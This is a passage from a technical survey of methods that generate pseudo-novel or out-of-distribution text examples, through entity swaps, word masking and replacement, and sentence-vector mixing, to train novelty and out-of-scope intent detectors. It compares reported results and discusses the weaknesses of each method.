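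Cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, treats each sentence separately. It trains the network to label every original "normal" and every altered sentence "novel", and it keeps training the network to be more certain that an altered sentence such as "a chef is driving a car" is novel. The ranking loss stops once the chef sentence scores 1 below the policeman sentence.

### Test sentences written by people

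To test the detector, Ma and colleagues built a dataset called NSD2, for Novel Scene Description Detection. The training part is drawn from more than six million captions in three image caption collections (COCO, Flickr30k and Visual Genome). They used captions because these often describe entities acting on each other, which they found less often in news, reviews and social media posts. To reduce cost, they limited the dataset to 20 common verbs, which left 202,681 training captions. Three verbs, "walk", "look" and "ride", account for about half.

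Five graduate students wrote the test set's 2,000 normal and 2,000 novel sentences. For each verb, one student wrote at least 100 of each kind and the other four labelled them. If the majority disagreed with the writer's label, the writer replaced the sentence. The students knew nothing about GAT-MA.

This test is fairly demanding because the novel sentences did not come from the swap generator. A detector that had learned only the generator's patterns would gain little from them unless the students' sentences happened to share those patterns. The same people also wrote both kinds of sentence, so the detector can't rely on differences in source or style. However, the voting makes the test cleaner than real use because it discards cases that people would disagree about.

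### Where the improvement came from

GAT-MA reached an AUROC of 89.22%. Ma and colleagues compared it with seven one-class classifiers, which try to enclose the normal data in a region or model its general shape, and with four language models trained on the same captions. They also trained simpler detectors on the swapped sentences. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Detector | Trained on swaps? | Loss on swaps | AUROC |
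|---|---|---|---|
| Best one-class classifier (one-class SVM) | no | – | 68.07% |
| Frequencies of single words | no | – | 76.76% |
| GPT-2 as a language model | no | – | 77.87% |
| BERT as a language model | no | – | 82.13% |
| BERT | yes | cross-entropy | 82.09% |
| BERT | yes | margin | 87.41% |
| Graph network | yes | cross-entropy | 83.80% |
| Graph network | yes | margin | 88.12% |
| Graph network with hypernyms (GAT-MA) | yes | margin | 89.22% |

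The other six one-class classifiers scored between 50% and 57%, close to guessing. Ma and colleagues suggest that these methods need normal examples that resemble each other, as pictures of a single digit do, whereas the captions cover many topics. A normal sentence about a park is much closer to an odd sentence about a park than to a normal sentence about a kitchen.

GAT-MA beat BERT used as a language model, the strongest competitor that saw no altered sentences, by 7.1 percentage points. Training BERT on the swaps with cross-entropy made almost no difference (82.09% against 82.13%). Changing to the margin loss added 5.3 points, the graph network another 0.7, and the hypernyms 1.1. Most of the improvement therefore required both the swapped sentences and a loss that compares each one with its original. The graph network, which gives GAT-MA its name, contributed little, and its exact share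 is hard to determine because the plain BERT detectors fine-tuned BERT while the graph network used fixed BERT vectors.

The paper doesn't explain why cross-entropy did so much worse. One plausible reason is that some swaps produce ordinary sentences, which cross-entropy trains the model to label as novel and the margin loss does not. Checking this would require counting or removing those sentences.

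Single-word frequencies alone ranked a novel sentence above a normal one 76.76% of the time. Ma and colleagues tried models of sequences of one to five words, and the one-word version did best, although it ignores word order and context. They scored each sentence by the harmonic mean of its words' probabilities, which depends mostly on the rarest word. GPT-2 did only slightly better than the one-word model. The students evidently used unusual words to describe unusual scenes, so a detector that learned from random WordNet nouns to flag uncommon words would look reasonably good on this test. GAT-MA scored 12 points higher than word frequency, which suggests that it learned more than word rarity, but only a version trained with everyday replacement nouns could show how much more.

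### Differences between verbs

AUROC varied widely by verb. It was 99% for sentences with "pull", "push" and "carry", 97% for "drive" and "travel", 81% for "swim", 73% for "jump" and "drink", and 69% for "eat".

This is probably due to the kind of oddness each verb allows. A scene with "push" or "drive" tends to be odd because the wrong sort of thing is doing the pushing or driving, and random swaps produce many examples of that. Almost any animal can eat or drink, so those scenes are often odd because of a particular fact about who is eating what. The amount of training data does not account for the difference, since "push" had 1,901 captions and "eat" had 15,822.

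Ma and colleagues give two examples of novel sentences that GAT-MA missed. In one, two children sit in a bar drinking spirits, though children are too young for alcohol. In the other, a dog eats onions, which are poisonous to dogs. WordNet's categories contain neither fact. By category, the sentences describe a person drinking and a dog eating food, which are both normal. The generator could produce the onion sentence by chance, but it would be just as likely to produce one with carrots and would label both novel.

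Rare words caused other errors. GAT-MA misjudged a sentence about a talapoin, a small African monkey, leaning down to drink at a zoo. Ma and colleagues attribute the error to the quality of the vector for "talapoin". The model would make the same mistake if it treated uncommon nouns as misfits.

### Named entities and background facts

Swapping common nouns works partly because knowing what the words mean is enough to spot a misfit. Anyone who knows English knows that a dog can't drive. But a name such as "Tom Ashdown" doesn't indicate whether the person is likely to be an inventor, so a detector needs outside facts to judge sentences with names. *Semantic Novelty Detection and Characterization in Factual Text Involving Named Entities* (Ma, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) describes a later detector, PAT-SND, that looks up both entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The paper's leading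 example is a sentence about Elon Musk playing a dishwasher in the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, which is unusual because sitcom roles normally go to actors and Musk is the head of a technology company.

The training data came from Wikipedia, where links identify the entities in a sentence. If Wikidata records exactly one relation between two linked entities, such as "cast member", a sentence mentioning both was assumed to express that relation. This assumption is sometimes wrong, but it produced 251,619 normal examples for 20 relations without manual labelling.

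PAT-SND works in two steps. A classifier built on BERT reads the sentence and decides which of the 20 relations it expresses. The system then discards the sentence and scores the triple of entity, relation and entity. To do so, it collects each entity's Wikidata entries, which pair a property with a value, as in "occupation: entrepreneur". For the relation $r$, it gives each property a weight and averages the values accordingly:

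$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(g_i)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j)}, \qquad h = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is a BERT vector for the value, and $g_i$ is a number the network computes from a BERT vector for the property's name, using separate parameters for each relation. (The full model averages several such sets of weights.) For the relation "cast member", the network learns to give a person's occupation a large weight and their given name almost none. A final layer turns the averages for the two entities, $h_1$ and $h_2$, into one score.

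The generator makes each pseudo-novel example by replacing one entity in a normal triple with a random one from the database. For example, it might replace Johnny Galecki, an actor in the sitcom, with the investor Warren Buffett. Because there is no similarity threshold, it could also choose an actor who never appeared in the show, which would make the triple false but not surprising. As before, training uses the margin loss and one new replacement per normal example in each epoch.

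For the test, five graduate students prepared 1,000 normal and 1,000 novel examples, 50 of each for every relation. They agreed closely on which were novel, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.91. PAT-SND reached an AUROC of 90.37%. The best of ten other detectors, BERT as a language model, reached 60.12%, and most scored near 50%.

That 30-point gap is weak evidence about random replacement as a training method, because PAT-SND had both the text and the facts, while the other detectors had only the text. When students wrote a novel example, they could change an entity's listed properties or invent new ones, and a detector with only the text had no way to know, for instance, an occupation that a student had made up. A fairer comparison would have given the same Wikidata entries to a detector trained without replacements. The result does show that random replacements,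 even without a distance rule, can be good enough to train a detector that has the relevant facts.

The weights also help explain why a statement is novel. In a test sentence that credits Tom Ashdown with the chess variant Triangular Chess, the highest weight among Ashdown's properties went to his occupation, "politician". To evaluate these explanations, two annotators marked the key properties of both entities in 100 novel examples. PAT-SND earned half a point for each entity whose highest-weighted property was one of those marked. It averaged 0.82 out of 1, against 0.16 for a random order. The average rose to 0.96 when a key property only had to be among the top two, and to 0.97 for the top three.

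These explanations are less specific than they look because the weights depend on the relation and the property's name but not on its value. For a given relation, the properties always come in the same order, whether the statement is odd or ordinary. The explanations show which property to check, but the reader has to notice that "politician" is the surprising part. The scoring formula has a related limit because, as Ma and colleagues write it, the final layer adds up one contribution from each entity. PAT-SND can learn that politicians seldom invent things, but it cannot learn that a geologist is likely to discover a rock formation and unlikely to invent a board game.

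Ma and colleagues acknowledge further limits. If the first step picks the wrong relation, the second step scores the wrong triple. This should be uncommon on the test data, since the relation classifier's F1 score, averaged over the relations, is 95.12%. PAT-SND also can't handle a relation that the database does not define, and the model grows with each relation added because every relation has its own parameters. GAT-MA needs no database of facts but requires an explicit verb, so Ma and colleagues could not include it in the comparison.

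### Keeping the replacements to familiar names

Both generators choose replacements from a much larger vocabulary than the normal examples need, so an unfamiliar noun or name may reveal which examples are pseudo-novel. *SERAG* (Moncla, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) took steps to prevent this. Its detector looks for facts that don't fit in a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object. The data are 30 daily snapshots from ICEWS18, a record of political events in the news, and contain 34,064 different facts.

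ICEWS18 has no labelled anomalies, so Moncla and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 write them. For each day, they gave the model up to 100 real events and asked it for new events that were historically, geographically or logically implausible. Every subject, relation and object had to occur in that day's real data. The researchers also discarded any invented event that matched a real one from the 30 days. A detector has to judge the combination of subject, relation and object, because it can't identify these examples by spotting words that never appear in normal facts.

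SERAG makes that judgement in two ways and averages the results. One part compares sentence-encoder vectors for the names of the subject, relation and object. The other uses a graph network to check whether the fact is consistent with the training data about the entities and their neighbours. SERAG reached an AUROC of 78.6% when the facts were split at random into training and test sets, and 73.7% when it was trained on earlier days and tested on later ones. LoGNet, the best of three adapted competitors, reached 65.9% and 63.2%.

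Moncla and colleagues also measured the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which reflects how many of the flagged facts really are anomalies. Because anomalies made up 10% of the test data, a random ranking would get 0.10. SERAG got 0.321 with the random split and 0.258 with the split by date. At the threshold that worked best on validation data, it found 45% of the anomalies in the random split, and 31% of its alarms were correct. These results are modest next to GAT-MA's and PAT-SND's. Familiar vocabulary could explain the difference by making anomalies harder to spot, but the datasets and detectors differ too much for the comparison to prove it.

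As the share of anomalies in the training data rose from 1% to 20%, SERAG's AUPRC rose from 0.231 to 0.382 with the random split and from 0.215 to 0.289 with the split by date. LoGNet, which trained on the same anomalies, did best with 2.5% in the random split and 1% in the split by date, so extra examples may not help every detector.

Restricting the vocabulary doesn't remove every clue either. Chao and colleagues wanted each phrase to be about as likely in a wrong answer as in a right one, which is stricter than requiring it to occur in both. GPT-4.1 may use certain countries or dramatic actions more often when it generates implausible events, and SERAG could learn those patterns. Moncla and colleagues acknowledge that their results may partly reflect patterns specific to the generator. This risk is greater than for GAT-MA or PAT-SND because GPT-4.1 generated both the training and test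 anomalies. No expert checked whether the generated events were implausible.

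## Masking and replacing words in normal text

Entity swaps don't need class labels. When labels are available, a trained classifier can help choose which words to change, since its predictions depend on some words much more than others. *OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) uses the example "Can you list the cheapest round trip fare from Orlando to Kansas City", which comes from ATIS, a dataset of flight enquiries with 18 intents. The intent of this request is "airfare". Cities appear in most kinds of flight enquiry, so a classifier has to rely mainly on "fare" and perhaps "cheapest". Without those two words, the request should no longer belong to its class, even though the other eleven words are unchanged.

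### Erasing the words a class depends on

Kim and colleagues turned this idea into Pseudo Outlier Exposure (POE) in 2023. POE needs the normal training sentences and a RoBERTa or BERT classifier already fine-tuned on them. The classifier condenses each sentence $x$ into a summary vector $f(x)$, and POE ranks the tokens by their attention weight in that vector. It replaces the top token with the mask token, a placeholder for hidden words in the encoder's pretraining, and measures the Mahalanobis distance from the new vector to the nearest class mean. POE masks the next token and measures again until the distance exceeds the largest one among the normal training sentences, then keeps that version.

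If ___ stands for the mask token, the airfare request might become "Can you list the ___ round trip ___ from Orlando to Kansas City". Each training sentence yields one such example.

POE then retrains the encoder on both kinds of sentence. Kim and colleagues call the result a rejection network, but it has no output for rejecting anything. It keeps its $K$ class outputs, and the usual cross-entropy loss applies to normal sentences only. The masked sentences enter through a contrastive loss on the vectors, which treats them as class $K+1$:

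$$\mathcal{L}_p = \sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} \lVert f(x_i)-f(x_p)\rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_n = \sum_i \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n\in N(i)} \max\{0,\; \xi - \lVert f(x_i)-f(x_n)\rVert^2\}$$

$P(i)$ is the set of other examples in the batch with the same class as $x_i$, and $N(i)$ is the set with a different class. The first sum pulls examples of the same class together. The second pushes examples of different classes apart until their squared distance reaches $\xi$, the largest squared distance between two same-class examples in the batch. During this training, POE also fills masked positions with random words from the encoder's vocabulary, which can produce inputs such as "the violin round trip carpet from Orlando". At test time, the detector uses an ordinary OOD score, and the Mahalanobis distance worked best.

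Kim and colleagues compared POE with six scores that need no retraining and three contrastive training methods. For three of the six scores, ODIN, ReAct and DICE, they chose the settings that did best on the test data, which gave those scores an advantage over POE. The table gives AUROC for RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score, averaged over five runs. The middle column shows results from training with the contrastive loss on the normal classes alone, without masked sentences.

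| Normal data / OOD data | Ordinary training | Contrastive loss only | POE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 / out-of-scope queries | 97.55% | 97.63% | 97.66% |
| CLINC150, half the training data / same | 96.81% | 97.38% | 97.48% |
| SST2 film reviews / Yelp | 64.64% | 90.16% | 92.76% |
| Yelp / SST2 | 91.04% | 97.10% | 97.59% |
| Five news topics / 36 others | 79.77% | 80.19% | 81.77% |
| IMDB / edited IMDB | 60.48% | 60.46% | 61.15% |

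Most of the improvement came from the contrastive loss, and the masked sentences added another 0.03 to 2.6 points. They helped most clearly in distinguishing Yelp reviews from film reviews. At a threshold that accepts 95% of film reviews, the share of Yelp reviews accepted fell from 60.2% to 36.8%. This is surprising because the change from film to Yelp reviews is a background shift, while the masked sentences were designed to lack the meaning of a class. The last row is a doubtful test because its edited reviews are IMDB reviews that people rewrote to reverse the sentiment. They are still positive or negative film reviews, so a sentiment classifier has no obvious reason to reject them.

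The gains were less consistent with BERT. On the smaller version of CLINC150, POE scored 96.19%, while ordinary training scored 96.81%. With RoBERTa, classification accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary training on all six datasets.

The choice of loss affected detection. When Kim and colleagues trained the network to give uniform probabilities on the masked sentences, as outlier exposure does, AUROC for distinguishing film reviews from Yelp reviews was 85.68%, seven points lower than with the contrastive loss. A uniform target constrains only the classifier's outputs, while the Mahalanobis score depends on the underlying vectors.

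### Keeping the keywords and masking the rest

*Pseudo-OOD training for robust language models* (Sundararaman, Mehta and Carin, 2022) proposed POORE a year earlier. POORE keeps the keywords and masks their context instead. For the airfare request, one output might be "___ you ___ ___ cheapest ___ ___ fare from ___ ___ ___ City". The approach comes from *MASKER* (2020), a training method meant to stop text classifiers from relying too heavily on keywords. A sentence that contains "fare" may not be a request for an airfare, so a classifier should not be confident when the input contains little besides keywords.

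The input is again the normal training data and a classifier, here BERT, already trained on them. POORE scores each word $v$ in the vocabulary by

$$I(v) = \frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{x}\Big(\sum_{i:\,v_i=v} a_i\Big)\,\hat{s}(x)$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight of the $i$-th token in sentence $x$ and $n_v$ adjusts for how often the word occurs. The factor $\hat{s}(x)$ is the sentence's Mahalanobis distance, rescaled to run from 0 for the most typical training sentence to 1 for the least typical. Words that matter in unusual normal sentences therefore rank higher than words that matter only in typical ones. The top-ranked words become the keywords, and POORE masks the other words at random. So the Mahalanobis distance helps decide which words survive, whereas in POE it decides when to stop masking.

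For training, POORE pairs each sentence $x$ with its masked version $\tilde{x}$ and adds a loss that rewards distance between their vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POR}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert f(x)-f(\tilde{x})\rVert_2$$

The other two terms are the usual classification loss and a loss for predicting masked keywords from their context. The procedure takes one extra epoch of training, so a developer can apply it to a classifier already in use.

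Unlike the margin losses in GAT-MA and POE, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{POR}}$ has no threshold beyond which it stops affecting training, and its weight matters a great deal. Sundararaman and colleagues tuned the weight separately on each dataset and chose 1, 0.01 and 0.00001, the last of which nearly removes the loss.

The POORE experiments use three dialogue datasets. In STAR, the OOD inputs are turns that annotators marked as ambiguous or out of scope. In FLOW, they are turns where the user strays far from the topic. In ROSTD, they come from an external source. Every column except the first uses the Mahalanobis score.

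| Dataset | Maximum softmax probability | Ordinary training | MASKER | POORE, MASKER's keywords | POORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR (104 intents) | 68.27% | 76.89% | 79.38% | 80.69% | 81.11% |
| FLOW (44 intents) | 61.10% | 73.13% | 72.99% | 73.41% | 74.08% |
| ROSTD (13 intents) | 91.49% | 99.45% | 99.41% | 99.52% | 99.51% |

Only on STAR was there a substantial gain over ordinary training with the same score. ROSTD left no room for one, and on FLOW the AUROC rose by about a point while FPR90 worsened from 63.8% to 69.3%. The fourth column isolates the new way of choosing keywords, which added at most 0.7 points of AUROC. It lowered FPR90 on STAR from 58.7% to 48.3%, so it may help more at some thresholds than the averages suggest. Sundararaman and colleagues did not run POORE without the separation loss. The nearest substitute is the step from the third column to the fourth, which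 mainly replaces MASKER's loss, which encourages uncertain predictions on masked text, with the distance loss. That step added 1.3 points on STAR and less than half a point on the others.

### Putting another word in its place

OutFlip replaces the important word instead of hiding it. Choi and colleagues adapted it from HotFlip, an attack on text classifiers. HotFlip replaces a word with a similar one that raises the classifier's loss as much as possible, so that the sentence keeps its true label and the classifier gets it wrong. OutFlip reverses both conditions. It looks for a dissimilar word that barely raises the loss, so that the true label changes and the prediction stays put. It works in five steps:

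1. Mask each word of a training sentence in turn and record how far the logit of the correct class falls. The word with the largest drop is the most important one.
2. For each class, list the five words that most often come out as most important. Skip any sentence whose most important word is not on its class's list.
3. Use the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if each vocabulary word $b$ replaced the important word $a$ at position $i$, which is $\partial L/\partial x_i^{(b)} - \partial L/\partial x_i^{(a)}$. Keep the 1% of words with the lowest values.
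4. Discard those whose word vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.3 with the original word, and pick one of the rest at random.
5. Keep the new sentence only if the classifier still assigns it the original class.

The classifier then trains on the results as an extra class, and OutFlip runs again on the new classifier, usually three times in all.

Choi and colleagues removed some intents from the training data of ATIS, SNIPS (seven intents, in English) and a Korean dataset from the company Kakao, then tested on all the intents. They measured macro F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes. With a quarter of SNIPS's intents known, a small convolutional network scored 34.2 with maximum softmax probability and 79.2 with OutFlip. That comparison is unfair to the baseline, which rejected an input only if its top probability was below 0.5. A quarter of seven intents is one or two, and with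 so few classes the top probability can't fall below 0.5, so the baseline could not reject any input. The better comparison is with a detector that trains with a large-margin loss and looks for outliers among the vectors, which scored 61.5. With three quarters of the intents known, OutFlip's lead over that detector shrank to 0.7 points (89.0 against 88.3). On Kakao, OutFlip scored lower, 86.9 against 90.6, probably because the Korean word vectors were poor and step 4 depends on them.

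The examples also helped other classifiers. With three quarters of the intents known, training BERT on examples made for the convolutional network raised its score on SNIPS from 70.5 to 86.9. Its score on ATIS did not change.

The airfare request is one of OutFlip's failures. OutFlip replaced "fare" with "airplane", turning the sentence into a flight request, which is another known intent. The classifier still predicted "airfare", so the sentence passed step 5. Choi and colleagues checked 200 of the ATIS examples by hand and judged 186 correct, meaning that they belonged to no known intent. Most of the errors came from the first two steps. "Denver", for instance, occurs in 797 of the 4,334 flight requests, so OutFlip could wrongly treat it as a word that defines the class. A correct example may still be something no one would say, because OutFlip drops HotFlip's rule that the new word must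 be the same part of speech.

A pretrained language model can supply more natural replacements. Lang and colleagues list one such method, by Shu and colleagues (2021), which creates OOD examples from normal ones. In the airfare request, the model might replace "round trip fare" with "parking garage", but it might also choose "return ticket", which would leave the intent unchanged.

*NoiER* (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2021) uses no model to choose words. For each normal sentence, it randomly chooses whether to delete some words, shuffle some, or replace some with random strings. Replacement could give "Can you list the 7Z round trip fare from Orlando to Kansas City". The classifier then learns to give these noisy sentences uniform probabilities, as in outlier exposure. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, AUROC rose from 77% to 82% when news headlines were the normal data and tweets about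 COVID-19 were OOD. It rose from 42% to 89% when tweets were the normal data and headlines and fake-news titles were OOD.

### Changing the background and keeping the meaning

In *BARLE*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2022) reversed the aim of an entity swap. They wanted to detect background shift, so their generator was meant to change the background features and keep the semantic ones. It turned the film review "a sane and breathtakingly creative film" into "a massive and perfectly executed painting", which is still praise but no longer about a film.

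The generator masks a random word that isn't a stopword such as "the", uses DistilBERT to find the 100 most probable words for that position, and replaces the masked word with one drawn from them. It repeats this until it has replaced a set share of the words. Besides cross-entropy, training uses one contrastive loss to separate the known classes and another to separate normal sentences from altered ones.

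As with any detector of background shift, this helps only if the classifier does worse on the new domain. The split between meaning and background also depends on the labels. BARLE might turn the airfare request into "Can you list the cheapest monthly rent from Brooklyn to Jersey City". This is a new class for an intent classifier, because the subject of the request defines the intent, but it is the same class in a new domain for a classifier that only separates questions from complaints. Duan and colleagues tested only sentiment and broad topics, with at most five classes, and did not test semantic shift.

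Duan and colleagues compared altered text with borrowed text, using the English half of a translation dataset as the borrowed outliers. With Amazon product reviews as normal data and IMDB reviews as OOD, RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7% without outliers, 72.7% with the borrowed text and 80.3% with BARLE's altered text. With Yahoo questions as normal data and news stories on the same topics as OOD, the figures were 88.8%, 94.5% and 96.0%. They chose the borrowed corpus arbitrarily, and a better match might have narrowed the gap.

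It is less certain that the altered sentences keep their meaning. Duan and colleagues scored the sentiment of the original and altered sentences with a word list and found that the two distributions overlapped closely. But the distributions can match even if the sentiment of many individual sentences changes. The generator has no mechanism to protect words that carry sentiment, and one of the paper's examples turns "this disappointed by a movie in a long time" into "this follows by a break in a limited budget", which no longer expresses disappointment.

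### Detecting damage instead of novelty

Masking or replacing words removes part of a sentence's meaning, but it also makes the sentence unnatural. Customers don't type mask tokens, and few would ask for "the cheapest round trip violin". A network can therefore separate altered sentences from normal ones just by recognising that they are unnatural. Such a detector would miss "Can you list the cheapest hotels in Kansas City", which is fluent and new, and might flag an airfare request with a word missing.

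Masking or erasing words can break a text, which is itself a kind of distribution shift. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), a paper on explaining model predictions, compares erasing or masking important words with having a language model rewrite them. It counts a text as out-of-distribution if a model assigns it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original texts. The rewritten texts stayed in-distribution even for a general-purpose model that had not been fine-tuned on the dataset, so the paper recommends rewriting.

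POE's experiments come closest to a direct check. Kim and colleagues also tried masking random tokens, and tested a slower method that finds important tokens by leaving out each one in turn. In a separate test, they left the masks in place instead of filling them with random words. The AUROC figures below are for RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score.

| Altered sentences used in training | CLINC150, half the data | SST2 / Yelp | IMDB / edited IMDB |
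|---|---|---|---|
| None (contrastive loss only) | 97.38% | 90.16% | 60.46% |
| Random tokens masked | 96.32% | 91.97% | 55.68% |
| High-attention tokens masked | 97.48% | 92.76% | 61.15% |
| Tokens found by leaving each out | 97.35% | 92.50% | 62.26% |
| High-attention tokens, masks left in place | 96.32% | 91.67% | 61.02% |

The results depended on which words were masked, not only on the sentence being broken. On CLINC150 and IMDB, random masking was worse than using no altered sentences at all, and choosing the right words removed the harm. Even then, the best result beat the contrastive loss by only 0.1 points on CLINC150 and 1.8 on IMDB. On Yelp, random masking worked nearly as well as the other methods, so most of the small benefit there doesn't depend on which words are masked. Leaving the masks in place instead of replacing them with random words lowered the CLINC150 score by 1.2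 points. Kim and colleagues attribute the advantage of random words to greater variety, but the same result would also be expected if the network had been learning to recognise the mask token.

NoiER's results look more like damage detection. Jang and Lukasiewicz trained DistilBERT with one kind of noise at a time and got these AUROC figures:

| Normal data / OOD data | Deletion | Shuffling | Random strings |
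|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines / tweets | 64.6% | 76.3% | 93.6% |
| Fake-news titles / tweets | 71.8% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Tweets / headlines and titles | 95.0% | 78.8% | 70.6% |

Jang and Lukasiewicz explain the reversal between the first and last rows by length. The headlines average fewer than ten words, so NoiER deletes few of them, and "HP shares tumble on profit news" means the same without the "on". Training on such sentences as OOD does harm. Another possible explanation is that the noise that worked best in each row was the one that made normal text look like the OOD data. Random strings make a headline look more like a tweet, with its usernames and hashtags, and deleting 40% of a tweet's words leaves something as clipped as a headline. Jang and Lukasiewicz also set the amount of noise with a measure that compares the classifier's confidence on normal and OOD text, so the tuning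 seems to have required OOD examples that a developer would not have.

None of the papers on POE, POORE, OutFlip, NoiER and BARLE reports how often the detector flags in-scope requests as unfamiliar when they are misspelt or shortened. People do type requests like "cheapest round trip Orlando Kansas City", which is close to what POE would produce as a pseudo-novel example.

*DROID* (2025), a detector of out-of-scope requests, also deletes or masks words, but it adapts one of its two sentence encoders by training it to give the damaged sentence nearly the same vector as the original. POORE instead trains its encoder to move the two vectors apart. Either approach can be right, depending on whether the missing words carried the intent, and random masking chooses words without regard to that.

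Recent work still uses word edits, but less often as the main source of examples. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) removes keywords or replaces them with random strings, much as POE and NoiER do, and trains a small sentence encoder to treat the results as out of scope. Regmi's *Image based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2026) uses a method close to OutFlip's on images. It disturbs the features that define a class, keeps the background, and raises the classifier's score for the original class. For text, Abbas and colleagues avoid broken sentences by having a language model write new ones. DROID uses borrowed questions and mixtures of vectors from two known classes as its out-of-scope examples. *SIM* (2026), which looks for anomalous words within a text, also makes its examples by moving vectors. The resulting vectors correspond to no actual sentence, and the paper describes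 this as an advantage.

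## Making examples in the model's internal representation

Several methods make their pseudo-novel examples out of the vectors that an encoder computes from sentences, and some never produce a sentence at all. Vectors allow finer changes than sentence edits, which replace whole words and offer nothing halfway between "fare" and "rent". A program can average two vectors or move one any distance in any direction, and the classifier on top of the encoder can still take the result as input. The program can also calculate which small change to a vector would raise or lower a loss.

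### Averaging sentences from two classes

The simplest of these methods comes from Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*. It encodes two training sentences from different classes with BERT, which turns each into a vector of 768 numbers, and takes a weighted average:

$$h^{\text{oos}} = \theta\, h_\beta + (1-\theta)\, h_\alpha$$

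Here $h_\alpha$ and $h_\beta$ are the two sentence vectors, and $\theta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In two dimensions, suppose a balance request has the vector (4, 1) and a transfer request has (1, 3). With $\theta = 0.5$ the mixed point is (2.5, 2), halfway between them. With $\theta = 0.25$ it is (3.25, 1.5), closer to the balance request. Mixed points are meant to fall in space that belongs to neither intent. With $\theta = 0.05$ the mixed point is (3.85, 1.1), which is almost the balance request itself. Zhan and colleagues value points this close to a known intent because they force the classifier to draw a tight boundary. But plots in *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection* (2022) show that some mixed points land inside a normal class.

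Averages always lie between normal sentences, so they poorly represent messages on unrelated subjects. To cover such messages, Zhan and colleagues add about half a million sentences from a question-answering dataset (SQuAD 2.0) and from Yelp and IMDB reviews. They label both the averages and the added sentences "unknown", then train a small network with $K+1$ outputs on all the data using ordinary cross-entropy. At test time, the network treats "unknown" like any other label, so the developer doesn't have to set a threshold.

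A typical batch contains four averages for every normal sentence and every borrowed one. The averages take little compute because BERT doesn't have to process any extra text. BERT is also trained along with the classifier, which probably matters because the network has to place the sentences in each class close together to label a point near the balance requests as unknown while still recognising the requests themselves.

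### How much the averages add

Zhan and colleagues tested the method on CLINC150, Banking (77 intents), StackOverflow (programming questions in 20 classes) and M-CID-EN (16 intents about Covid-19). They trained on a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes and treated the rest as unknown. The table gives the F1 score for the unknown class, which combines the share of flagged messages that are unknown with the share of unknown messages that the detector flags. Each cell compares the best of five detectors trained without outliers to the new method, with scores averaged over ten runs.

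| Dataset | 25% of classes known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 83.0 → 92.4 | 84.2 → 90.3 | 83.1 → 86.3 |
| StackOverflow | 66.1 → 74.9 | 60.9 → 71.9 | 62.3 → 65.4 |
| Banking | 62.5 → 80.1 | 60.4 → 67.3 | 56.9 → 60.7 |
| M-CID-EN | 56.3 → 91.2 | 61.0 → 82.4 | 58.7 → 69.0 |

In the 25% column, about four in five CLINC150 test queries are unknown, so labelling every query unknown would give an F1 of 89, higher than any of the five competitors. With 75% of the classes known, doing so would give about 58, which makes the smaller gain in that column better evidence of real detection. With 25% known, the new method also raised the average F1 on the known CLINC150 intents from 67.3 to 80.4, so it was not simply rejecting more queries.

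The five competitors lack outliers, but they also differ from the method in other ways, so an ablation on CLINC150 is more informative about the outliers' effect. It measures overall accuracy, with "unknown" counted as one of the labels.

| Classes known | No outliers | Borrowed sentences only | Averages only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.8% | 37.6% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| 50% | 38.8% | 48.6% | 83.1% | 88.3% |
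| 75% | 57.4% | 69.6% | 84.2% | 88.1% |

The averages produced most of the improvement. Many of the unknown queries came from CLINC150 intents left out of training, and borrowed text had also done poorly on new classes in Xu and colleagues' tests. Borrowed sentences still added four to six points beyond the averages alone, and their source hardly mattered. With 25% of the classes known, accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% whether the sentences came from the large collection, Banking or StackOverflow.

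Adding more averages does not always help. On Banking, accuracy was similar across a wide range of quantities but dropped clearly when each batch had 5,000 averages and 100 normal sentences. Zhan and colleagues suspect that too many of the averages fell inside known classes. The fifty-to-one imbalance could also explain the drop.

### Later uses of mixtures

*DROID* uses the same formula but keeps its two encoders fixed and trains only about 1.56 million parameters on top of them. It also reintroduces a threshold, which the developer sets using normal data alone.

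A different design comes from Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*. Their detector, EliDecide, mixes several sentences with different labels, using random weights that usually let one sentence dominate. There is no extra class. Each known class $k$ gets an ellipsoid, which contains every vector $z$ with

$$\lVert A_k(z-c_k)\rVert \le \Delta_k$$

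where $c_k$ is the class mean, $\Delta_k$ is the average distance of the class's training vectors from it, and $A_k$ is a learned matrix that sets the ellipsoid's shape. Training expands the ellipsoid when a normal sentence of the class falls outside it, and contracts it when a mixture falls inside or comes close. EliDecide assigns a new input to the class with the nearest mean and rejects it if it lies outside that class's ellipsoid. Zou and colleagues report better results than nine earlier methods on CLINC150, Banking and StackOverflow. Zhan's classifier was not one of the nine, so the comparison doesn't show whether the ellipsoids improve on an extra class.

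A mixture's length can also reveal that it is artificial. EliDecide scales every sentence vector to length 1, but its mixing formula does not rescale the result, and a mixture of different unit vectors is always shorter than 1. An equal mixture of two vectors at right angles has length 0.71. An ellipsoid could therefore use a shortcut, similar to recognising a mask token, and exclude many mixtures by being thin in the direction of the origin, where no real sentence lies.

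### Generating examples at the edge of the normal data

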